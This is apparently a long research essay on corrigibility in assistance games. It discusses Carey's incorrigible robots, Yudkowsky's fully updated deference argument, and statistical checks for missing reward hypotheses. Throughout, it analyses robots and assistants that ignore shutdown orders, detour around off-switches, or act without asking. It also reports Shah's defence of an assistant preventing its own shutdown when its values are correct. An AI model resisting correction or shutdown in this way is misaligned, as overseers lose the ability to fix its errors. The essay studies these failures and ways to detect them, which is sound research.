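The cup robot starts out willing to defer and loses that willingness as evidence accumulates. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a robot that ignores correction from the first move. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of assistance games.)

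In the simplest game, the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The person's reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, but in 10% of systems a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

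| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutting down, where available | 0 | 0 |

The person can order either action, and the robot treats the order as evidence about θ. A sound robot learns from the order which action is better. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value for the person is negative whatever they order. At best, it is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if no robot were faulty.

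Carey then adds a shutdown button that the person can press after the robot has started on the risky course but before it does any damage. If the robot is free to weigh the instruction like any other evidence, the button changes nothing. A faulty robot can learn only about θ from the press, and under its formula carrying on scores higher than shutting down for both values of θ. The robot also assumes that the person errs in up to 1% of cases, so it can always explain the instruction as a mistake.

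If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the game becomes worth playing. The person can order the safe action and then press the button if the robot heads for the risky one. Sound robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a detour around the place where the button works, a faulty robot takes it because the person might press the button, and the value of the game is negative again.

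Carey tries to remove the motive for the detour by changing the reward for shutting down:

- With a large reward of 100, faulty robots accept shutdown, but sound robots want to shut down too. Nobody gets any use out of the system, and the game is worth 0.
- With a reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on, the outcome depends on trivial side effects. If the detour costs the robot 0.01, it goes to the button and obeys. If the detour earns it 0.01, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button.

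The faulty robot in Carey's games has the wrong reward formula, whereas the cup robot lacks a feature. Carey's robot has the right parameter, with the right two values and the right prior. For Bayesian updating, though, the two faults are alike. Carey's robot can represent a risky action worth 2 or 54, but not one worth −50. When θ is 1, the true reward function is missing from its hypothesis space, and neither an order or instruction nor perfect knowledge of θ can add it.

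The games also show that uncertainty alone is not enough to make a robot defer. Carey's faulty robot can be completely unsure about θ and still ignore the person, because the same action is best under all its hypotheses. The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the robot assigns some probability to its action being worse than stopping.

Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that estimate weights on features and then take the best action according to the estimate. Such a robot never follows an order to take an action that no available weights would make best. Suppose a cup robot with adjustable weights can choose from three paths: one low and fast, one high and slow, and one halfway between them on both measures. Suppose also that only the halfway path keeps the cup away from the person. No weights on lowness and speed make that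 path score strictly higher than both of the others, so the robot won't take it when told to, even if that is the first order it receives and it has no earlier evidence about the person.

The earlier theorems don't rule this out. As Carey explains, their guarantee that a robot does no harm on average by departing from orders assumes that it has the correct posterior over the person's reward. In practice, this would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and rewards is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, any of which could contain an error.

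Carey's broader argument doesn't depend on the 10% error rate in the games, which is only an illustration, or on the reversed sign, which testing might well catch. People need a shutdown button most when some other part of the system has failed, so the button should not rely on the prior and the reward formula being right. Carey would therefore put it in a small, separate module with code that engineers could verify.

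### Reasons not to defer when the model is right

Even a robot whose hypotheses include the truth may have reasons not to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a client. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to the client, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure the client would want it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Deferring to a client whose answer is always right has an expected value of 40.5, because it avoids an average loss of 5 in one case out of ten.

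Even a small chance of a misleading answer removes this thin margin. The assistant might mishear, or the client might be lying or deceiving themselves. If answers mislead with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The rule from Wängberg and colleagues gives the same threshold. The odds are 9 to 1 and the average gain is nine times the average loss, which is equivalent to odds of 81 to 1 at equal stakes.

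Neth uses the example to separate learning the client's answer from deferring to it, which *The Off-Switch Game* treats as nearly the same. Learning the answer before deciding never lowers the assistant's expected reward, but deferring also requires the assistant to comply. At ε = 2%, the assistant would book whatever the client said, so learning the answer gives exactly the same expected reward as booking at once. Deferring gives slightly less, so an assistant could listen to every objection and still ignore it.

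One could object that an assistant with good reason for its confidence is right not to defer, and Neth accepts this when the prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the person's reward correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. Once answers can mislead, deference depends on the prior, and a correct prior over rewards is presumably just as hard to specify as the reward itself. This seems the strongest part of the critique, and the cup robot, with its harmless-looking prior, is an example of the problem.

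Neth also doubts that advanced systems will always value information. The standard proof assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update incorrectly, and it can then be rational to turn down free information. These are possibilities, and Neth does not estimate how often they would matter.

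Repeated rounds create a milder problem. Freedman and Gleave note that in a game of 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down in the first round learns only that its current proposal is bad. It may do better to stay on, do nothing for a moment and propose something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this, because a person who still says "shut down" must think that none of the robot's other options is worthwhile either. They add that, unlike the cup robot, the robots in their examples usually pause or gather information after a refusal and are unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. A robot with many rounds may also learn so much in other ways that it no longer needs the person's verdict, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

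Private information can lead an assistant to stop deferring to a person, even if the person is perfectly rational and asking for a verdict carries no penalty. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

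| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Their best choice is to allow it on the new system and refuse it on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant then sometimes runs legacy code on the new system, where it fails, but it also gains 3 by running it on the old system, where the person would have refused.

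The assistant doesn't necessarily defer more often to a better-informed person. In a variant with three system versions, it always defers if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant acts alone on one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also find cases where the assistant defers less after it gains a limited way to send messages. But if it can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. In the file example, one message naming the type of code would raise the average payoff to 2.

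In these games, not asking maximises the payoff that the person and the assistant share, by construction. Garber and colleagues argue that it could still do harm, because the payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. For example, if the function left out the person's wish to keep a backup of the files, the assistant would still run legacy code without giving them a chance to object.

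## Is the fault in the certainty or in the missing hypothesis?

The cup robot has two faults. It has no hypothesis about distance from the person's body, and it becomes nearly certain of one of its other hypotheses anyway. Researchers disagree about which fault matters more. A better list of hypotheses would solve the problem if the main fault is the missing hypothesis. If the main fault is the certainty, any assistant that learns well enough will eventually stop accepting correction, even with a good list. Much of the disagreement concerns the problem of fully updated deference.

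### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI believes that people know which function is correct, and that whatever they pursue will score fairly well under it.

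The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It can continue with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue a compromise between U₂ and U₃, or shut down and let people pursue their own goals. Shutting down beats the compromise if

½ · U₂(u) + ½ · U₃(u) < ½ · U₂(v₂) + ½ · U₃(v₃).

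Here u is the outcome of the AI's best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach if U₂ or U₃ were correct. People can be much less capable than the AI and still do better in this comparison, because they know which goal to aim for. But this requires the possible goals to conflict. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe filled with equal parts of each probably scores better on average than anything people would do.

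Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, in which the AI avoids shutdown, learns as much as it can about which function is correct, and acts on the result. Suppose the AI's best outcome under the correct function scores 1, an outcome aimed at the wrong function scores 0, and the compromise scores 0.5 under both. People would score 0.7 on their own, and learning lowers the AI's score by 0.05.

| Policy | Score the AI expects |
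|---|---|
| Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 0.5 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0.5 |
| Compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 0.95 |

People's only advantage over the AI is that they know the goal, and the AI can learn it from them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them.

A designer can't keep an AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can never find out which utility function is correct. The AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour depends on the correct function, and in that case it can learn about the function by watching them. It handles any uncertainty it considers unresolvable by maximising the average of the remaining functions, weighted by their probabilities, and that average works like a single fixed utility function.

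The last step of the Arbital article is about an AI that is still learning. If people can predict that it will want to run things without interference once it has all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too. A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved them that way. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI will behave from the start as if it had already updated.

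### Which steps hold

The sixth policy wins only if the AI thinks the people at the button are making a mistake. Suppose the AI believed that they wanted exactly what it was trying to maximise, never erred, and knew that it could stay on and learn. If they still pressed the button, it would take that as proof that staying on was worse, and shut down. Yudkowsky's AI instead believes that people pursue something that only resembles the correct function.

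The comparison also depends on what people do after the shutdown. As a reader commented on the article, they would probably repair the AI and restart it. If the AI expected the repaired version to score above 0.95, it would prefer to shut down. But it judges the repair by its own hypotheses. Suppose a designer wants to add the distance hypothesis to the cup robot after 200 choices. The robot can work out from its records that it would then take the far path every time. Under the low-path hypothesis, that loses 2 in every B task, or 0.8 per task at the original mix, even though the person would gain 0.8 per task.

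The claim about foreseen updates holds for shutdown but not for the AI's other decisions. At even odds, the cup robot can foresee that it will become nearly certain of one of its two hypotheses, though not which one. Under either, a person carrying the cup themselves would lose 0.24 per task, while the robot expects to lose almost nothing once it has learned. With a million tasks ahead, it expects to gain about 238,000 by staying on, so even before it has seen a single choice, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. But it still has a reason to ask which kind of path the person prefers, which it wouldn't have if it behaved as though it had already updated.

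The robot also can't foresee everything its designers can. Someone who knew about the distance preference would be about 97% sure that, after 200 choices, the robot will favour the low-path hypothesis by more than 99 to 1. The robot considers itself equally likely to end up favouring either hypothesis. It could foresee the result only if it had a separate, better model of the person's behaviour, and it would then favour the low-path hypothesis at once.

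### Blaming the prior

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that Yudkowsky's example gives the true human utility function a probability of zero, because the AI considers only U₁, U₂ and U₃ while people want something else. Vendrov thinks any supporter of learning under uncertainty would agree that the true function needs a nonzero prior. Such a prior is easy to describe, for instance by giving some probability to every possible computer program, but it may be intractable to use. Vendrov treats that as a separate problem. If the true function is among the three and the AI's beliefs are accurate, the AI refuses to shut down only when shutting down would be worse for people.

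An AI could still be capable and mistaken. Vendrov notes that its code might contain an error, though almost any approach carries that risk. Developers might also select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs, because careful doubt is a disadvantage in a competitive market.

Yudkowsky grants much of this. If designers could write a prior that reliably led to people's true values, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed and would have little need to correct it. He objects that, as of 2017, no proposed prior of this kind had survived scrutiny.

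Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, made the same objection as Vendrov in an exchange with Yudkowsky, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In Alexander's example, an AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour and then no longer needs them. Russell answered that this could happen only if the prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He said an AI with a weak prior would converge gradually, and would meanwhile act cautiously and ask permission.

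Russell added that a prior might safely leave out the true function if it included a close substitute. If an AI that maximised the substitute gave people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than on their own.

That is right about the substitute's value, but the AI also has to settle on the substitute. Suppose the cup robot had a third hypothesis, in which the person's weight on distance is 10 instead of the true 2. A robot that acted on this hypothesis would take the best path every time. But the hypothesis predicts that the person will almost never take the near path, and they take it in 11.9% of choices. Its divergence is therefore 0.827 nats per choice, against 0.609 for the low-path hypothesis, so the robot still settles on low paths. A designer could fix this case by letting the weight vary. But in general, a close substitute protects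 people only if it also predicts their behaviour better than the badly wrong hypotheses do.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring well before it is absolutely certain, when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects that by then, any rule people currently know how to state will have led the AI far from human values. The exchange doesn't prove so general a claim, but the cup robot does stop asking at odds of only 39 to 1. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell's reassurance that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty" about people's preferences. The cup robot weakens that reassurance, because it overrides the person without ever being completely certain.

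In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes machines that treat their predictions about people as uncertain and incomplete. A posterior over a fixed list of hypotheses can represent uncertainty about which one is true, but not the possibility that the true one is missing.

Russell is more cautious about such assumptions in *Human Compatible* (2019). He compares the perfectly rational person in theorems about assistance to the perfectly rigid beam in engineering. No real beam is rigid, but the calculations work if it bends only slightly. But under heavy compression, a slight bend increases the sideways force, which bends the beam further until it fails. Russell suspects that assuming a rational person is much worse than assuming a rigid beam. The cup robot resembles the compressed beam because its error leads it to ignore the vetoes that could have corrected it.

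### Why some researchers expect the prior to be wrong

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, answered Vendrov that many researchers aren't willing to set the prior aside. Uncertainty alone doesn't keep an AI correctable after it has learned all it can, so its designers still need a method that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think this is very hard and hope that a correctable AI would spare them from solving it. They mostly expect the prior to be wrong, or the data to be insufficient to settle what people want, so an argument that starts from a correct prior assumes away the problem that worries them.

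Christiano cites an essay by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans on how inverse reinforcement learning goes wrong. In one example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One simulated observer assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. After six days, it is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort. Another observer allows that she may give too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident of this. When Alice finally does the task, the first observer explains her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began.

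The first observer could represent how much Alice cared about the task, but not her procrastination. An assistant's certainty is therefore trustworthy only if its hypotheses include the right reward together with the right account of how the person chooses.

Even small errors in a system's account of a person's plans can matter. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that knows about the goal could do better only if it understands the plan almost perfectly.

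Log loss is somewhat more forgiving. If the wrong hypothesis gives another boring day a 99% probability every day, its total loss over the 100 days is 5.6 nats. A hypothesis with the right goal does worse than that if it gives each day's action a probability below about 94.6%. It could make up the difference by predicting details, such as which parts of the task the person practises most. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this always happens. They note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists thought the trees were closer to how language works.

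According to Christiano, Russell accepts that it may be hard to infer people's values correctly even with unlimited data, but hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. People would then always have a good enough prior to be happy for AI to act on its best guess. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell suggested that machines could build a general prior from books and other records of human behaviour, then refine it for each person. Christiano finds Russell's hope for cognitive science mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

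To keep pace, however, people must be able to replace the prior as their understanding improves. That is easy if they retire each system and build the next from scratch. But a system that is already sure of its values may resist the new prior, as the cup robot would resist the distance hypothesis. Russell's hope therefore depends partly on people being able to correct the system, which uncertainty was meant to make possible.

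Some recent proposals don't rely on uncertainty to make an agent accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts with an agent that can reject changes to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent them in other ways. It then gives the agent a new goal that rewards the same actions without the rejection. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task.

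### When the truth is on the list and the data can identify it

In this case the AI's growing certainty does no harm. A cup robot with the distance hypothesis and enough choices from A and B ends up taking the far path every time. It expects to save the person 0.24 per task compared with carrying the cup themselves, and it does. Yudkowsky is right that such a robot stops deferring, but the person loses nothing by it, as Vendrov argues.

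Shah defends assistance games by arguing that an assistant with correct values can acceptably stop people from switching it off. He compares this to a toddler who wishes their parents were dead during a tantrum. Parents who cared only about the toddler's good still wouldn't comply. People distrust machines that pursue a fixed reward because they expect the reward to be wrong, but in this case the reward is correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that AI systems tend to treat human override as a penalty, but it makes an exception for a similar case, an agent with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people.

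It is hard to know whether a particular system is in this position. Shah agreed when another researcher objected that an assistant nobody can switch off leaves less room for error. A commenter on Vendrov's post suggested using the prior to learn people's preferences and inspecting the result before building it into a powerful agent. That would give people a chance to find a mistake while they could still correct it.

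### When the truth is on the list but the data can't identify it

Sometimes the robot just hasn't seen enough data yet. For example, a cup robot might have the distance hypothesis but have seen only A. If it gives the low-path and distance hypotheses equal probability in its first B task, it values waiting for a verdict at 0.98, even if it thinks 1% of verdicts are wrong. Its uncertainty keeps it deferential, as Russell expects, and the verdict helps settle the question.

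In other cases no observation would help. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted without valuing it. Both theories can make the same predictions across a wide range of situations, so even unlimited data on Bob's choices might not show which is true. An assistant that asks before offering him a cigarette can't tell from his answer if he would accept either way.

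The assistant then decides by averaging over the theories. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to the theory that Bob values smoking, in which case a cigarette is worth 1 to him, and 40% to the theory that he is addicted, in which case it is worth −1. The average is 0.2, so the assistant offers him cigarettes. If a cigarette were worth −2 to him under the addiction theory, the average would be −0.2 and the assistant wouldn't offer them.

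Yudkowsky's point about unresolvable uncertainty holds here, even though the assistant never becomes certain. It stops deferring because it has nothing left to learn from Bob's answers. The true theory has a nonzero prior, as Vendrov requires, but that doesn't protect Bob. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* makes the related argument that observations can't reveal preferences without added assumptions about how the two are connected. On this view, a designer's main problem is choosing the update rule, and the prior is of little use.

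### When the truth is missing from the list

The original cup robot is in this position. After 200 choices, it expects to save the person 0.24 per task by staying on. But once it takes the low path every time, the person loses 0.56 more per task than they would by carrying the cup themselves. Over a million tasks, it expects a gain of about 238,000 and causes a loss of about 562,000.

Removing either fault would prevent most of this harm. If the robot had the distance hypothesis, it could become just as certain and lose almost nothing. Without that hypothesis, a robot that always waited for and obeyed the person's verdict would lose about 0.02 per task if 1% of verdicts were wrong, plus 0.05 for the time spent asking. The actual robot loses 0.8. Vendrov is right about where the error comes from, and Christiano has good reason to want a safeguard that doesn't depend on avoiding it. The safeguard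 can also fail without certainty, as in Carey's shutdown games.

Yudkowsky thinks uncertainty could preserve deference here only if the AI believed that its reasoning about people's goals would go wrong even after accounting for this belief. The closest comparison in the Arbital article is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose, so any decision gives them a reason to change it. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether any decision theory can turn this kind of self-doubt into a willingness to be shut down.

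## Whether poor predictions reveal the missing reward

After 200 choices, the cup robot is nearly certain of the low-path hypothesis, even though that hypothesis has predicted the person's choices worse than a coin toss would have. The robot could discover this reason to doubt itself by comparing its predictions with those choices. That comparison doesn't require a new decision theory, but Bayesian updating alone doesn't include it.

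### Why updating gives no warning

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes an agent that learns only by updating its probabilities. The agent is certain from the start that one of its hypotheses is exactly true and that it will converge on that hypothesis, even when the truth is missing from its list. The statistician who built the model knows it is only an approximation, so Gelman and Shalizi want the statistician to test it from outside.

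The designer could instead add a hypothesis called "none of the above". Updating on it requires specifying how probable each choice would be if none of the robot's rewards were right, and Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a hypothesis can change the posterior substantially. Suppose the designer gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand and assumes that, under this hypothesis, the person's choices would look like coin tosses. It would gain 0.281 nats per choice on the low-path hypothesis and overtake it after about 22 choices on average. If the designer instead assumed that the person would take the high path 90% of the time under "none of the above", it would never overtake the low-path hypothesis.

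### How well the favoured hypothesis should predict

Every hypothesis implies how well it would predict if it were true. Its expected log loss per choice would be

−Σ P(c | r) · ln P(c | r),

where the sum runs over the options. Under the low-path hypothesis, each low choice adds 0.127 nats to the loss and each high choice adds 2.127. If the hypothesis were true, the person would take the high path 11.9% of the time and the loss would average 0.365. The person actually takes the high path 42.4% of the time, so the loss averages 0.975. Treating every choice as a coin toss would give 0.693.

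The robot can calculate the expected loss from its hypothesis and the actual loss from its records without knowing the true distribution. The gap between the two losses, 0.609, equals the hypothesis's KL divergence only because the hypothesis happens to predict behavior exactly as unpredictable as the person's actual behavior.

If the low-path hypothesis were true, the average loss over ten choices would have a standard error of 0.205, so the typical gap is about three standard errors. This overstates the evidence against the hypothesis, because the average loss over so few choices is far from normally distributed. A typical run of ten contains about four high choices, and if the hypothesis were true, 2.3% of runs would contain at least four.

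In the table, a run fails the check if a true hypothesis would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly as the one the robot favours.

| Choices seen | High choices expected if the low-path hypothesis were true | Average high choices seen | Runs that fail the check | Runs over 99 to 1 for either hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 91% | 60% |
| 50 | 6.0 | 21.2 | over 99% | 81% |
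| 200 | 23.8 | 84.8 | practically all | 98% |

After ten choices, no run both fails the check and reaches 99 to 1. A robot that confident has seen at most three choices that contradict its favoured hypothesis, and three would not be unusual if the hypothesis were true. By 50 choices, nearly every robot that is certain also fails the check. The check therefore helps only if the robot keeps watching. A robot that takes over the carrying once it stops asking questions has typically seen about four choices, too few for the check to help.

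### Posterior predictive checks

Statisticians use a general version of this test called a posterior predictive check. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace it to work by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in the 1980s. It has four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
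3. Calculate some measure of misfit for both data sets.
4. Repeat many times and record how often the simulated misfit is at least as large as the real one. This share is the posterior predictive p-value.

Gelman and colleagues extended the method to measures that depend on the hypothesis, such as log loss. After 200 choices, the cup robot's simulated people would have taken the high path about 24 times, give or take 5, but the real person would have taken it about 85 times. No practical number of simulations would produce a count that high.

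The check doesn't need a better hypothesis to compare with. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Similarly, the cup robot could learn that its model is wrong without being able to represent distance from the body.

But with enough data, almost any model fails a check of its predictions. Suppose a robot has the distance feature but gives it a weight of 2.2 instead of 2. It takes the best path every time, yet after about 2,100 choices its predictions are typically three standard errors off. A designer who shut the robot down then would lose a good assistant. Gelman and Shalizi therefore use checks to find out how a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. When their model of American voting didn't fit the 2008 election, they changed it so that support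 for a candidate could both rise and fall as income increased, instead of following a steady trend.

Someone still has to choose how to measure misfit. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) gives this job to an AI critic. The critic proposes measures, applies them to people's real responses and to many simulated data sets, and reports only statistically significant differences. Its measures can use only the columns in the data set, so if the cup robot's log doesn't record where the person stood, the critic can't directly test whether distance matters.

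Many checks also assume that observations are independent, which may not hold if the person adapts to the robot. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) develops a test that one agent can use on another's actions without making that assumption. The test checks whether the agent's model could have produced the actions it saw, rather than which of several models fits them best.

### Obeying first, then testing the model

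Milli and colleagues give a robot a simple way to test for missing features before it starts to act on its own judgement:

1. Obey the first B orders.
2. Treat each of these orders as if it were the first. Find the weights that make that single order most probable, and note whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights.
3. If the share of orders that pass is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, keep obeying for good.
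4. Otherwise, estimate the weights from all the orders so far and take the best action under them.

In the simulation, the robot used its first ten orders for this test. When features were missing, it earned more than a robot that skipped the test, and when none were missing, it did equally well.

The rule works because, after a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot follows that order whenever some available weights would make the ordered action best, provided that the robot may use large enough weights. If the features are right, nearly every order should pass, so a low share of passing orders suggests that some features are missing. If the robot uses the posterior mean instead, its prior can outweigh the first order even when the features are right, so a low share would be ambiguous.

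However, the test can often fail to detect missing features. If the robot lacks one of the simulation's ten features, it describes each of the ten available actions with nine numbers. With ten points in nine dimensions, there are almost always weights that make any given point the best, and every order then passes the test. If the robot has only one feature, varying its weight can make at most two of the ten actions the best, so the test has a good chance of detecting the problem.

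The original cup robot also passes the obedience test. It always chooses between two paths, and each path is best under one of its hypotheses. The log-loss check catches this robot because it uses how often the person takes each path, while the obedience test uses only whether each order makes sense by itself. The obedience test would work in the earlier three-path example, because the person mostly orders the halfway path, which isn't best under any available weights.

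### Faults that only the right data reveal

The original cup robot is an easy case because its existing data contradict its favoured hypothesis. If it had seen only situation A, its expected and actual loss would both be 0.365, and a check would fail no more often than it does for a true hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi say that passing a test is evidence for a model only to the extent that a wrong model would probably have failed.

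Flexible weights can also hide the fault, even if the robot sees both situations. The robot with continuous weights adjusts them until it predicts the observed 57.6% rate of low choices. Its expected and actual log losses are then both 0.682. If A and B occur at random, the robot's record of heights and speeds looks exactly like one from a person with a slight preference for low, slow paths, so no test on that record can distinguish that person from the one the robot observed.

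Part of the problem is that the robot fits and tests its weights on the same data. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) notes that this can distort the p-values of posterior predictive checks, and proposes testing on data the model hasn't seen. New data with the same mix of A and B would not help the cup robot. But if B made up 90% of the new choices, the person would take the low path only 19.5% of the time, and the fault would soon show.

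The robot could also find the fault without knowing what to look for, by asking the person to make the same choice 20 times with nothing in the room moved. It would expect about 11.5 low choices but see about 17.6 in layout A and 2.4 in layout B, which are 2.8 and 4.1 standard deviations from its prediction. If the person chooses afresh each time, something that stays fixed within a layout must be affecting their choices. Someone who just repeated their first answer would produce the same pattern.

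Bobu and colleagues note that a more expressive hypothesis space can explain each input separately, so the robot may mistake a missing objective for slight noise. Eventually no single hypothesis can explain all the inputs together, but that takes much more input, and the input has to be varied. They say that researchers still need to work out how a robot should ask for varied input.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that a feature varies little across demonstrations if the person is controlling it. The robot measures each feature's variance and compares it with simulations in which an agent either pursues or ignores that feature. In the cup example, whether the path is far has a variance of 0.105, against 0.25 for someone indifferent to distance. Lowness has a variance of 0.244, so a robot that measured both would have a strong hint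 that the person cares about distance.

High variance is harder to interpret, because the person may be indifferent to a feature or may have paid too little attention to it. Demonstrations alone can't show which is true, so the robot tells the person which of its features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In a later method for choosing questions, Merker and colleagues ask the person to focus on the uncertain features, then interpret the answer as if nothing else had influenced it. If the person was thinking about a feature the robot doesn't measure, the robot would misread the answer.

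The choice of questions also matters for detecting preferences that no numerical reward can reproduce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit a score to each item and measure how far the observed margins between items differ from the differences in score. They prove that this test can't detect any lack of fit if the comparisons form a tree, with no closed loop. For example, if people compare response 1 with response 2, and response 2 with response 3, some set of scores will always fit both margins exactly, so the test can't detect a cycle unless people also compare response 3 with response 1.

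Singh and Davidov found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams. For large sets of items, they show that their overall test has no power when the cyclical part of the preferences is too small, so it could miss a few cycles among thousands of responses. Their tests also detect only cycles, so the person with the cup would pass, because a reward for distance produces none.

Recent work on language models looks for faults in the learned reward itself. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for responses that a reward model scores wrongly, without requiring prior knowledge of which attributes influence the score. Further training on such responses made reward models more robust on average. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, to detect preferences that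 depend on unstable features. Both methods seem better suited to finding features that a reward model wrongly relies on than to finding a consideration that it omits.

If the reward is unrestricted, a check of the model's predictions can't fail. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model fits a person's behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often they take it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also notes that a standard model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being taken. But Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects can identify their reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards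 into choices.

### Faults that behaviour can't reveal

Carey constructs a case in which the test from Milli and colleagues gives false reassurance. At every step, a person chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's world model treats them as a single action. The person always takes the better one. The robot records the same action each time, so it predicts that action perfectly and passes the test. When the robot then starts to act for itself, it performs the worse version whenever it selects the merged action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

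More orders would not help, because the robot would record them all the same way. A person watching would see the mistake immediately, but if they objected by giving another order to take the better action, the robot couldn't recognise it as an objection.

A failed check doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Gelman and colleagues give an example from brain imaging, where a model of 22,464 counts had a misfit of about 30,000, when anything above about 23,000 was implausible. They rejected the model, but the misfit could have come from an error in the assumed physics of the scanner, extra variation in the counts, or the division of the image into pixels.

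The cup robot's designer would face the same problem. The four repairs below all predict the person's choices exactly as well as the true reward does, with a log loss of 0.365, but they lead the robot to take different paths.

| Repaired explanation | Part of the model that changes | Path the robot takes in A | Path the robot takes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person likes distance and usually picks the better path | Reward | Far | Far |
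| The person likes closeness and usually picks the worse path | Reward and model of the person | Near | Near |
| The person likes low paths but usually picks the worse path in B | Model of the person | Far | Near |
| The person likes low paths, and the robot's height sensor is upside down in B | World model | Far | Far |

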